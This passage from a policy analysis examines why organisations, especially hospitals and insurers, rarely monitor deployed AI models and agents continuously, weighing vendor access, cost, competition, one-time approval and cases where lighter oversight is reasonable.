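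Lack of access to a vendor's model does not necessarily prevent oversight. Banks also buy models from vendors, and SR 11-7 still required them to test those models with their own data. Similarly, 55% of health insurers use third-party components in their AI systems, yet most of the surveyed companies say they test for drift.

Two proposals, if adopted, would show how much access to vendors' information affects monitoring. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, suggest that policymakers consider requiring healthcare AI vendors to provide monitoring after deployment. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* describes a framework that NAIC discussed in August 2026 for outside models used to price and underwrite property and vehicle insurance. Vendors might have to supply change logs and validation records, while insurers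 would remain responsible for testing and monitoring. If insurers with change logs retested their models soon after each change, that would show that lack of information had been an obstacle, but if they didn't read the logs, there would be another cause.

### Cost and size

Monitoring costs small organisations more per decision because the number of decisions that staff need to check barely depends on how many the agent makes. If a claims handler's time costs $50 an hour, checking 50 decisions a day costs about $208, or $76,000 a year. That is 21 cents a claim for the invented insurer. An insurer with only 50 claims a day would have to check every one to detect a doubling of the error rate equally fast. It would pay the same $76,000, or about $4.17 a claim, and its staff would do roughly as much work as if they had no agent.

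In 2024, 62% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had evaluated or monitored all or most of their predictive models after launch, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. The gap by hospital size was narrower, with 65% of large hospitals and 53% of small ones having done so. This suggests that sharing specialists across several hospitals may matter more than the size of any one hospital.

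Participants in the NIST workshops said that long tasks by agents are especially expensive to evaluate. One complained that an organisation took months to clear even studies exempt from the usual rules on research with people. At UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, monitoring involved dashboards, a weekly review and a governance group drawn from several professions, according to *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*. The article warns that hospitals which treat this work as ordinary IT overhead may not notice that it takes staff away from other services.

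Cost explains differences within a sector better than differences between sectors. A large hospital system can afford monitoring as easily as a medium-sized bank, yet the interviewees at large teaching hospitals described improvised checks. Giving small hospitals a free shared monitoring service would test this directly. If few used it, or nobody acted on its alarms, money would not have been the main obstacle.

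### Competition

People in both studies blamed the pressure to move quickly. Owens and colleagues heard that hospital staff are well aware of biased and ageing models but fear being "left behind". Workshop participants described developers who want to "move fast and break things" even where mistakes have serious consequences, and said that vendors have little reason to build monitoring tools unless customers will pay for them.

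Careful evaluation may also slow adoption. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that hospitals with strong local evaluation of predictive AI were more likely to plan to use generative AI within a year than to be using it already. A hospital worried about its rivals could see such a delay as a disadvantage.

Competition alone is a poor explanation for why continuous oversight is rare outside banking. Banks compete fiercely and still monitor their older models. Only 48% of government-owned hospitals had monitored all or most of their predictive models, compared with 81% of for-profit hospitals, which presumably face more commercial pressure. Many for-profit hospitals belong to chains, though, so a few head offices may account for much of the difference. The explanation would be stronger if hospitals with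 several nearby rivals monitored less than similar hospitals with none, which researchers could check with existing survey data.

SR 11-7 applied to a bank's competitors too, so paying for validation did not put it at a disadvantage. A hospital that monitors voluntarily bears a cost that competing hospitals can avoid.

### Approvals that happen once

Another explanation is that organisations and regulators think of approval as a single decision. The best evidence comes from health care. Owens and colleagues say medical AI is regulated mainly through one-time validation, and a review cited in the article on hidden labour found that 25 frameworks for clinical AI covered planning more often than later action. Once a hospital has bought and tested a product, the project is officially finished and its staff move on to the next one.

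Yet aviation has both a demanding initial approval and demanding checks afterwards, so one doesn't rule out the other. A single approval also can't explain why organisations neglect the many systems that no regulator approves. The invented claims agent would probably need no product approval in Europe or the United States, and neither would most hospital billing and scheduling software.

Medical devices offer the best way to test the effect of requiring oversight. The FDA required the maker of Fibresolve to run another study after release, but it doesn't require this for every AI device. Researchers could compare similar devices with and without the requirement, and count how often hospitals and makers found and corrected a decline in performance.

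### Where less monitoring is reasonable

Some organisations have good reason to go without continuous oversight, because many agents can't do much harm. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have people review riskier ones. Only 13% reported fully autonomous operation. A company that already approves every important action has less to gain from continuous measurement, if its reviewers pay attention.

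Whether continuous monitoring is worthwhile depends on how much an agent's errors cost, as a rough calculation shows. If the claims agent's ten additional errors a day cost somebody a total of $3,000, a monitoring programme costing $76,000 a year pays for itself, from society's point of view, by catching one such fault a year about 25 days sooner. If the agent only summarises internal meetings, and each mistake takes up five minutes of a colleague's time, worth about $4, ten additional mistakes a day would cost about $40. It would take more than five years for those mistakes to cost as much as one year of monitoring. For that agent, a complaints button and an occasional check of a few summaries would be enough.

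Monitoring can also do harm. To check whether an agent in a therapy app is giving good advice, a person or a program must read what patients told it in confidence. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether monitoring should depend on risk. Some AI features in ordinary commercial products, such as spelling suggestions in a word processor, are surely too small a change to need separate monitoring, and participants also asked where to draw that line.

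Insurance regulators are moving towards such distinctions. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* reports that they are developing a four-level risk scale, and standard summaries of each model that could help them decide which models need the most oversight.

A company can only decide that an agent needs little monitoring if it knows that the agent exists and what it can do. The 82% of organisations that found unknown agents, and the companies that can't account for unsanctioned ones, had made no such decision about them. Retired agents raise the same problem. Only 21% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey have a formal process for removing them, and an agent that nobody uses may still have a working login. An up-to-date list of agents, recording each one's owner and permissions, costs far less than measuring every agent's decisions and doesn't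 require anyone to read a customer's file.
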